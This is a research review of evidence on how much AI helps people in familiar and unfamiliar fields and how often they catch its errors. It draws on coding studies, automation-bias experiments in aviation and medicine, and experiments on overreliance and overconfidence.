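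If somebody would never have attempted a task without AI, time saved may not be a sensible measure of the gain. A programmer might use AI to build in an hour a tool that would otherwise have taken her a week, but without AI she might have decided it wasn't worth a week and skipped it. In its May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) therefore asked about the value of people's work separately from its speed. Its example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without AI but doesn't matter much to the project. Respondents reported that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR expects estimates of speed to usually be higher.

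The JetBrains answers suggest the same caution. 59% of respondents named experiments and learning that had not yet brought any tangible benefit when asked what kind of value their week's tasks had created. AI may well save people the most time in unfamiliar fields but still add more value in fields where they know which problems are worth solving.

### What knowledge of the task contributes

The strongest evidence that familiarity helps people use AI comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It analyses about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated how much the user appeared to know about the task, from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never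 used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce.

A model also judged whether each session had achieved what the user wanted. The strictest measure also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. By that measure, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while people at the intermediate level and above succeeded in 28–33%. When something went wrong, experts still met the strict standard in 15% of sessions and novices in 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic adjusted these figures for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user had a software job.

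Success rates with AI don't measure uplift, however, because the data don't show how people would have done without it. Suppose novices would have completed 2% of these tasks on their own and the more knowledgeable users 25%. AI would then have raised the novices' success rate by 13 points and the others' by roughly 5, so the novices would have gained more despite succeeding less often. Other baselines could reverse this result.

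The expertise ratings were based partly on whether the user tended to correct the AI or the AI tended to correct the user. A session that went badly for reasons unrelated to expertise could therefore make its user look like a novice, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success. The analysis also doesn't follow individual people from familiar to unfamiliar tasks.

Still, there are good reasons to believe that knowledge helps. Liang's model of AI-assisted work includes the effort of specifying what is wanted, but it assumes that the person knows what they want, and someone new to a field may not. In Anthropic's data, an expert's typical instruction led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's, so experts handed over more work at a time.

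Experienced people also intervene. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed 99, and found that they planned the work, supervised the agents closely and kept them away from complex tasks and the most important business logic. Scientists seem to do something similar. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academics. Within the same type of task, the academics asked for clarification, checks or revisions more often when their request needed more scientific expertise.

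Novices are less able to make up for bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial in which AI did little to help novices. The AI had frequently given them incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill, a common explanation for such results, may not be the only reason. An expert might have noticed some of the errors, though the transcripts can't show that.

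In Anthropic's data on sessions that produced code, people with software jobs met the strict standard 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. That gap is much smaller than the one between novices and everybody else, which suggests that AI makes up for not knowing how to program better than it makes up for not understanding the problem. Most of the benefit of understanding the problem comes by the intermediate level, as intermediate users did almost as well as experts.

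Uplift may rise as a task becomes less familiar and then fall once the person no longer knows what to ask for, which may explain why the evidence seems to conflict. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well, so they could tell the AI what they needed even when a particular technique was new to them. This explanation is a guess from separate studies, none of which followed the same people across the whole range of familiarity.

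The alignment researcher who needs a confidence interval is well placed to gain from AI, because she can describe her data and say what the interval is for. However, a person can know enough to get a useful answer without knowing enough to check it. The accountant can catch mistakes in her script, because a script that breaks an accounting rule gives results she recognises as wrong, but the researcher can't tell from her knowledge of AI agents that an interval from 43% to 53% is too narrow.

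### Uplift and checking on the same task

No study appears to have measured both uplift and the detection rate for the same people on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. METR's trial came fairly close. It measured time saved or lost, and 75% of its developers said they read every line of AI-written code. But METR did not count the errors they missed, and the share of suggestions they rejected doesn't show how many they missed, because people reject correct code as well as wrong code. In the JetBrains survey, 49% of the 67 substantive answers about how people had lost time described wrong or poor output, but these answers cover only problems that somebody noticed.

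*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people produced with AI and how well they understood it. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The students took a quiz on web programming beforehand, and afterwards they answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

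Among students with the chatbot, those who had done better on the quiz built more accurate games. Among students with the agent, nearly everybody built an accurate game, and quiz scores did not predict accuracy. So the agent probably helped the weaker programmers most, although the stronger ones had little room to score higher. In both groups, students who had done better on the quiz understood their code better, but students with the agent understood theirs much less well overall. The accuracy of a student's game added almost nothing to predictions of how well the student understood it.

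The people who gained most from the agent were also among those who least understood its work, as the wider claim predicts. But the experiment compared different students, not the same student on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Understanding the agent's work is also different from detecting its errors. Students may notice that the game declares the wrong winner even if they can't explain the function, and they may overlook a bug in a function they can explain.

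In a company, AI may save one person time while someone else finds the errors. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents made programmers more productive, but colleagues then took longer to review the code, commented more and sent a larger share of it back for revision. Measuring only the programmer's time would therefore overstate the saving. The extra revisions suggest that more problems reached the reviewers, but we can't tell from the firms' records how many the reviewers missed.

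## Are people worse at catching AI errors in fields they do not know?

People are usually worse at catching AI errors in fields they do not know, but the difference is smaller than one might expect because experts also miss many of them. In the best-known experiment, the most experienced doctors missed more than half of the AI's wrong suggestions, and in another, experts did no better than anyone else. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a panel of specialists can supply the right answer. Most of it compares junior people with senior ones, so it is only indirect evidence about skilled people working in an unfamiliar field.

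### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever the map or a gauge showed an event that needed a response. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

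An *omission error* is missing an event because the aid doesn't announce it, and a *commission error* is following a wrong instruction. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though instruments on the same screen contradicted those instructions.

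Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The aid helped a lot with the 88 events on which it was right. So an aid can reduce total errors while adding some that people would hardly ever make without it.

Ignorance can't explain these errors, since every student could read a gauge and would have recognised nearly all of the aid's failures if they had looked. To catch an error, a person has to look for it and then recognise it, so the detection rate is the probability of looking multiplied by the probability of recognising the error once they look. Someone who checks half of an AI's outputs and recognises 90% of the errors in that half will catch 45% of all the errors. Unfamiliarity with a field makes errors harder to recognise. Its effect on looking is less clear, because a newcomer might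 check more carefully out of caution or might not bother because she would learn little from it.

According to Aviation Today, people stop looking because they take shortcuts, put in less effort when they share a task, and treat the computer as an authority. In Skitka's data, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A follow-up with 144 students found that pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained automation bias mainly by attention. When several tasks compete, people attend less to whatever the automation seems to be handling, and they may look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Their review found the bias in experts as well as beginners.

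Trained pilots also fail to catch automation errors in their own field. Aviation Today reports that in simulated flights, a false message warned of an engine fire. The pilots knew beforehand about five other signs of fire that they could check, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. They then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire, so they had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had learned from years of reliable automation that checking was rarely worth the effort.

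Medical specialists using AI can also overlook cancers of a kind they could find on their own. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

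### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast images. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

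| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which of its radiologists could catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, the moderately experienced readers did only slightly better than the beginners, while the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, did better by a wider margin. That group had five people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is believable.

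The experiment includes no readings without suggestions, so it can't rule out that the 12 images with wrong suggestions were simply harder and that beginners would have done badly on them anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does include this comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked without AI. When they saw the AI's false marks, the share fell to 23% for inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. For moderately experienced readers, it fell from 60% to 47%.

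So the beginners could read these scans about as well as the experts, but the AI's errors misled them. A lack of knowledge about aneurysms doesn't easily explain this, at least on these scans. Experience seems to have helped people keep a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it. There were only 30 such readings per group, so the finding of no effect at all among the experts is tentative.

Neither experiment quite tests what happens when a researcher works in a neighbouring field. Gaube and colleagues (2021) came closer. They gave chest X-rays, with advice that was sometimes wrong, to radiologists and to doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who were fully trained but less expert at this task. Radiologists thought less of the advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the other doctors did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever source it was attributed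 to. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Part of what looks like excessive trust in AI is probably a general tendency to rely on advice when unsure.

Evidence from the wider literature is more mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, all with at least 30 participants (a rule that excludes the mammogram experiment). Two of the studies reported that experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts. However, of the 11 studies that examined how expertise affected clinicians' use of AI advice in general, only four found that experts followed it less, and the other seven found no clear relationship.

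Jackson and colleagues counted nine studies in which AI helped the accuracy of experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. In one of the nine, Yu and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, years of experience and specialisation did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited.

Some of this disagreement comes from what the studies measured. A clinician who agrees with an AI less often may be catching its errors, or may be rejecting good and bad advice alike. Overall accuracy with AI also combines cases where the AI was right, in which non-experts have more to gain, and cases where it was wrong, in which they have more to lose. These effects can cancel out, so experts and non-experts can benefit equally from AI even if they catch its errors at quite different rates. "Expert" also means different things in different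 studies. It can mean a subspecialist compared with other senior doctors, or a resident compared with a medical student.

Knowing about AI is different from knowing the task. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how well members of the public in nine countries identified aircraft with an AI's help. People with the least background in AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An AI researcher who uses AI in an unfamiliar branch of statistics might therefore have a fairly sensible idea of how far to trust such systems in general, but still be unable to tell whether a given analysis is right.

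### How many wrong suggestions got through

The mammogram figures allow a rough estimate of the undetected error rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The estimate assumes that the percentages apply to the 40 images of the main test, of which 28 had right suggestions and 12 had wrong ones. A radiologist who gave the correct category to an image with a right suggestion must have agreed with the suggestion. The estimate also assumes that a radiologist who gave an incorrect category to an image with a wrong suggestion had accepted that suggestion, although she might have chosen a different wrong category.

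On average, inexperienced radiologists accepted 22.3 correct suggestions and 9.6 wrong ones, so 30.1% of the suggestions they accepted were wrong. Very experienced radiologists accepted 23.0 correct suggestions and 6.5 wrong ones, so 22.1% were wrong.

The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. On these assumptions, the inexperienced radiologists' checking achieved nothing. They rejected 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and 20.3% of the right ones, so rejecting a fifth at random would have worked equally well. The very experienced radiologists cut the error rate by about a quarter.

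The second assumption makes the estimates too high if readers often picked a different wrong category. If they did so in a quarter of those cases, the undetected error rates would be about 24% and 18%, and beginners would still miss more errors.

Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that these readings had no consequences for patients. If the suggestions were wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists' behaviour stayed the same, the undetected error rates would be 5.0% for the least experienced and 3.4% for the most experienced. But their behaviour would probably change, because people have less reason to look for errors they rarely find.

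In the earlier invented example, accepted work was six times as likely to be wrong on the unfamiliar task as on the familiar one. Here the ratio is only about 1.4, mainly because the experts caught about half as many errors as in the example.

The difference was smaller still in an experiment with a real AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) showed 22 endoscopists videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and asked them to identify the cases with cancerous or precancerous tissue. Their published counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions, one without the AI and one with it. The next table compares figures calculated from these counts with those for the mammograms. It treats the endoscopists' diagnoses as yes-or-no answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong must have agreed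 with the AI.

| | Mammograms: inexperienced | Mammograms: very experienced | Endoscopy: non-experts | Endoscopy: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 20% | 46% | 37% | 33% |
| Right outputs rejected | 20% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Undetected error rate | 30% | 22% | 12% | 13% |
| Correct with AI's help | 62% | 71% | 75% | 74% |
| AI alone correct | 70% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

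The endoscopy experts caught no more errors than the non-experts, but there were only four experts, and the AI was wrong in just 42 of their decisions. The two groups also had fairly similar experience. The non-experts had practised for ten years on average and had treated 19 cases, while the experts had practised for 15 years and had treated 33. Since both groups were experienced, comparing them can't reveal much about newcomers, but it does show that a decade in a field doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

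### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance costs accuracy too, and there is some evidence that experts are more prone to it.

In the endoscopy data, when doctors got the diagnosis wrong on their own and then saw a correct one from the AI, non-experts changed their minds in 70 of 183 cases (38%) and experts in 16 of 57 (28%). Roser and colleagues also found that experts were significantly more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with, but this finding rests on five decisions. In interviews, endoscopists often could not give a specific reason for ignoring the AI, and some said only that it "did not feel right".

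In a 2026 study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The AI disagreed with the first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In those cases, professors accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%.

After rejecting the AI's answer, professors gave a correct final diagnosis in 11 of 26 cases and senior residents in 14 of 30. Subtracting these from the study's totals gives 8 of 48 for junior residents. Professors overruled the AI at about twice the rate of senior residents and were right about as often when they did.

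The professors would have gained little by deferring to the AI. They were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they insisted on their own view, so the AI could have been right in at most 15. For the junior residents, the AI could have been right in as many as 40 of 48 cases. The residents' rejections probably did the most harm, even though the professors rejected AI advice more often.

So the junior residents, like the technology specialists at IG, may often have rejected good output. But across the whole ear study, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed only 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones.

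### Wrong advice from language models

An image-reading system produces a mark or a category. A language model can also produce reasons for its answer, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer might be harder to resist than an incorrect mark on a scan.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Roughly 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors had the model's original recommendations, while the other half had a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases.

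Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered ones. The first group's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group's diagnoses must have been correct nearly 30 percentage points less often than the first group's on the cases with errors. That gap includes doctors who never looked at the recommendations.

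It is unclear from the trial whether more experienced doctors resisted the errors better. It is also unclear whether the training helped, because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had received it. No group worked without AI, so some of those cases may have been difficult anyway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

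Deliberately inserted errors also differ from a model's natural ones. Some may be easier to spot because they clash with the rest of the text, but researchers can choose errors that matter clinically, while many natural ones are harmless. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such cases than GPT-4o, but the trial measured how doctors respond to an error once it is there, and a better model's remaining errors are no easier to notice.

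*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, found no sign that doctors simply copied the chatbot. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. Wholesale copying would presumably have made the notes easier to tell apart. But this kind of comparison would not detect occasional errors, such as a doctor who writes all her own notes but is misled by the chatbot in one case out of fifty.

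### When does a person improve on the AI?

A human check can make an AI's output less accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two. Where people were better than the AI at the task, adding the AI improved their results, but where the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse.

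A likely reason is that a person working with AI has to decide, case by case, whose answer to use. She can usually tell when the AI's answer is better than hers if she knows the task better than it does. When the AI is better at the task, she often can't tell, and some of her corrections will replace right answers with wrong ones.

The results in the previous table fit this. Without AI, non-expert endoscopists were correct in about 68% of cases and experts in about 71%. Both groups reached about 74% with AI, but the AI alone scored 85%. The inexperienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time if they had copied every AI suggestion, but they scored about 62%. The very experienced radiologists scored 71%, roughly one percentage point better than copying. The biology novices described earlier also often scored lower than the models they were using.

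Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in their AI would have led to correct assessments in around 16% more cases. That figure includes the 165 decisions in which an endoscopist was wrong and the AI was right, but omits the 55 in which the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. The endoscopists therefore rejected three correct AI answers for every AI error they caught. Copying the AI would have led to a net 110 more correct decisions, or about 11%, which is still a large gain.

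People and AI seem to work together less well on open-ended reasoning than on reading images. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez discusses, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By contrast, in a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%.

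Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how much work checking takes. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it. A doctor checking a diagnosis argued from a long case history has to do much the same reasoning as she would to reach one herself, so even a model that is better than she is may add little to her performance. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a consistent finding that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate.

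Taken at face value, these results are an argument against human checking wherever the AI is more accurate than the person, but people can only act on that if somebody knows where the AI is more accurate. The researchers knew because they had an answer key. A user without one has to judge from the outputs she has seen, and the people who were worst at catching errors are poorly equipped to do that.

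Professionals can fail to notice an AI's errors for a long time. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anybody had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its output with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The clinicians who received those alerts knew a great deal about sepsis, but they saw the alerts one patient at a time, and the failure was visible only across many patients.

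## Do people hold back when they cannot check?

Missed errors would matter much less if people didn't use AI for work they can't check. Many professionals say they roughly follow this rule, but they also describe giving AI work in fields they barely know, often because it looked simple. In experiments, most people accept wrong answers from AI even when they could easily have checked them or declined to answer. Self-restraint probably reduces the problem, but it depends on people knowing what they can check.

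### What Anthropic's staff hand over

The most detailed account of how AI researchers delegate is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published by one of the companies that make the models. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Those figures predate several generations of models, but the reasons staff gave for delegating are probably less out of date.

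Staff tended to hand over work they could easily check. One praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also gave it self-contained or boring tasks, and code whose quality hardly mattered, but mostly kept high-level design for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

But staff also delegated work in areas they barely knew, provided it seemed simple. One used Claude where they had "low context" but thought "the overall complexity is also low". Another relied on it for Git and Linux problems without knowing either very well. This is often sensible, because a person can check that a missing file is back without understanding the command that restored it. However, it relies on people who know little about a task to judge how complicated it is. For example, calculating a confidence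 interval for 400 test runs looks simple to anyone who doesn't know that the grouping of the runs matters.

Some interviewees used Claude for subjects peripheral to their expertise to save time, while others kept to subjects they knew so that they could verify the output. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for routes they didn't know. They had likewise asked Claude for code in SQL, which they didn't know, before trusting it with Python, which they did. This engineer therefore began relying on Claude where they were least able to check its work. Another interviewee gave Claude firm directions on subjects they knew well, but on others would often "ask it to be the expert".

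A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague. Only someone experienced would have recognised the problem. A newcomer who had resolved to reject anything suspicious would probably have accepted the solution, because it would not have looked suspicious to them.

Staff also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. This work included dashboards, exploratory experiments and small tools, and was often outside their core expertise. Before AI, people often left a job undone if they lacked the skill for it, which was a crude but effective way of keeping them from work they could not check.

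The transcripts show what people did as well as what they said. Between February and August, people gave Claude more complex tasks and intervened less often. In the average session, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This doesn't prove that people checked less, because they may have checked just as carefully at the end, and better models need less correction along the way.

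The survey has several weaknesses. The first item in the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, was the respondent's name, so employees were not anonymous when they told their employer what they thought of its product. About half of the responses came from posts on internal message channels, where enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The lowest answer to the question about full delegation was "0–20%", which does not separate people who could delegate nothing from people who could delegate a fifth of their work. The survey did not ask how well respondents knew the tasks they delegated or how they checked the results, so the split over expertise comes only from the interviews, and Anthropic gives no numbers for it. People can also misjudge their own work with AI, as the developers in METR's study misjudged their speed.

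### A rule that people break

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. In deciding whether to use AI, they gave more weight to whether they could check the result than to the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One said, "I'll never use it for something I've never done in my life." Bastos and Ribeiro conclude that newcomers avoid AI where they know least, which is the opposite of what Hayati and colleagues heard from academics working across two disciplines.

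Their own interviews suggest that conclusion is too strong. Most participants said AI let them do things like finish tasks in languages they had not mastered or use libraries that were new to them. One developer said he would not give AI work on a library he already knew, which is nearly the reverse of the rule. In a financial project, he had also let AI implement a business rule he had not mastered. The client noticed the error, and the team had to roll back operations. He was one of three participants whose deadlines already factored in AI use, so he may not have felt free to be cautious.

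Another participant used AI to add Google Maps to an application without knowing the subject. This broke the rule too, but it was reasonable, because he knew he couldn't judge the result and asked a colleague who could to review it.

Nearly all the participants said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that it had made them dependent. Bastos and Ribeiro warn that such accounts may make people's practice sound more rational than it is. But a person can sincerely try to delegate only what she can check and still accept bad work, because she may be wrong about what she can check.

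A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone has 200 tasks in an unfamiliar field, and the AI gets 20% of them wrong. She would catch 90% of the errors on half of the tasks, but only 10% on the other half. If she delegates everything, she will accept 180 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, an undetected error rate of 11.1%. If she delegates only the tasks she can check well, the rate falls to 2.4%. But if she mistakes half of the hard-to-check tasks for easy-to-check ones and delegates those too, the rate is 8.4%. She then does 50 tasks without AI, but the error rate falls by less than a third of what it would if she sorted the tasks perfectly.

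### Confidence in the wrong check

People easily make this mistake in security, because insecure code usually runs normally. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe it was secure. Codex is long obsolete, so the experiment is weak evidence about the code that AI writes today, but it is still a good example of misplaced confidence.

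Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in many kinds of office work and collected 936 examples. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. People usually have less confidence in themselves in an unfamiliar field, so this suggests that they may scrutinise the AI's work less when they most need to.

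But it is only a correlation between people's own reports. Someone who asks AI to reformat a list has good reason to be confident and little reason to think critically. The survey also didn't measure whether people who reported more critical thinking caught more errors.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Experiments can measure restraint directly by letting people decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

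In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a later experiment, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, and were reminded of this at every question. The table shows the results. The last row is calculated by subtraction, assuming all the shares are out of six questions.

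| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

On these figures, the average paid participant would lose about three cents without AI and 36 cents with it. Access to AI also reduced the number of correct answers, so some people must have abandoned answers they would have got right alone.

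These people could recognise their own ignorance, since those without AI admitted it about a third of the time. AI probably raised their estimate of the chance of being right. With equal rewards and penalties, declining to answer is the better choice only if that chance is below 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 with AI and 37.7 without it. If those ratings roughly match probabilities, people with AI acted sensibly on a badly mistaken belief.

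The experiments show how people respond when AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. Most people have found that AI is usually right about simple facts, and the participants were not warned that these questions were different. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might decline to answer more often if they were used to a more even mix of right and wrong advice. But the effect did not depend on people choosing to consult the AI. When its answers appeared automatically, unpaid participants declined only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

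### Accepting answers that are easy to check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions that, unlike the colour of a film uniform, they could work out by thinking. The questions were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Checking this takes a few seconds of school arithmetic.

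Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some questions and an obvious but wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access consulted it on slightly over half of the questions. They followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 46% of the problems. Those with access solved 71% when the AI would give the right answer and 32% when it would give the wrong one. Those with access were also more confident on average (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall reliably when more of the AI's answers were wrong.

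If right and wrong advice were equally common, 46% of the answers people accepted would have been wrong, barely better than the 50% they would have got by accepting everything. The puzzles needed no specialist knowledge, so it looks more like people didn't check than that they couldn't. Ability still mattered, because people who did better on a separate reasoning test followed fewer of the wrong answers.

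In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. By the same calculation as before, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 48% to 38%. So people can become more discriminating, but these participants still accepted more than half of the wrong advice on problems that most adults know enough arithmetic to check.

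### Overestimating the AI-assisted result

People might rely on AI more cautiously if they knew how well they were doing with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and to consult GPT-4o at least once on each. Participants scored 13.0 on average but thought they had scored 16.5. About 59% described relying heavily on the AI, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

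A second experiment suggests that AI does not make people more overconfident. It had 452 participants, included a group without AI, and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their own score accurately. People with AI scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while those without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount.

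After the first experiment, participants estimated that GPT-4o alone would have solved about 17 or 18 of the 20 problems, but it actually averaged 13.7. If they believed it was that good, copying its answers was reasonable, and much of their overestimate of their own scores may reflect their overestimate of the AI.

People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. Someone who double-checked only the answers they felt unsure about would miss many of their mistakes. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. In the second experiment, the group without AI was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so this too is a general human weakness that AI did not remove.

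### Not knowing that you cannot judge

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) points out that people must judge their own understanding when they decide whether to delegate a task. But this judgement often draws on the same knowledge as the task. The alignment researcher in the earlier example knows that she never learned hierarchical modelling, so she knows that she can't check the code. Suppose instead that she had never heard that runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. She would ask for an ordinary confidence interval, recognise the formula from an introductory course and confirm the arithmetic. She would feel that she had checked the analysis because, not knowing about this similarity, she couldn't see that her check was inadequate.

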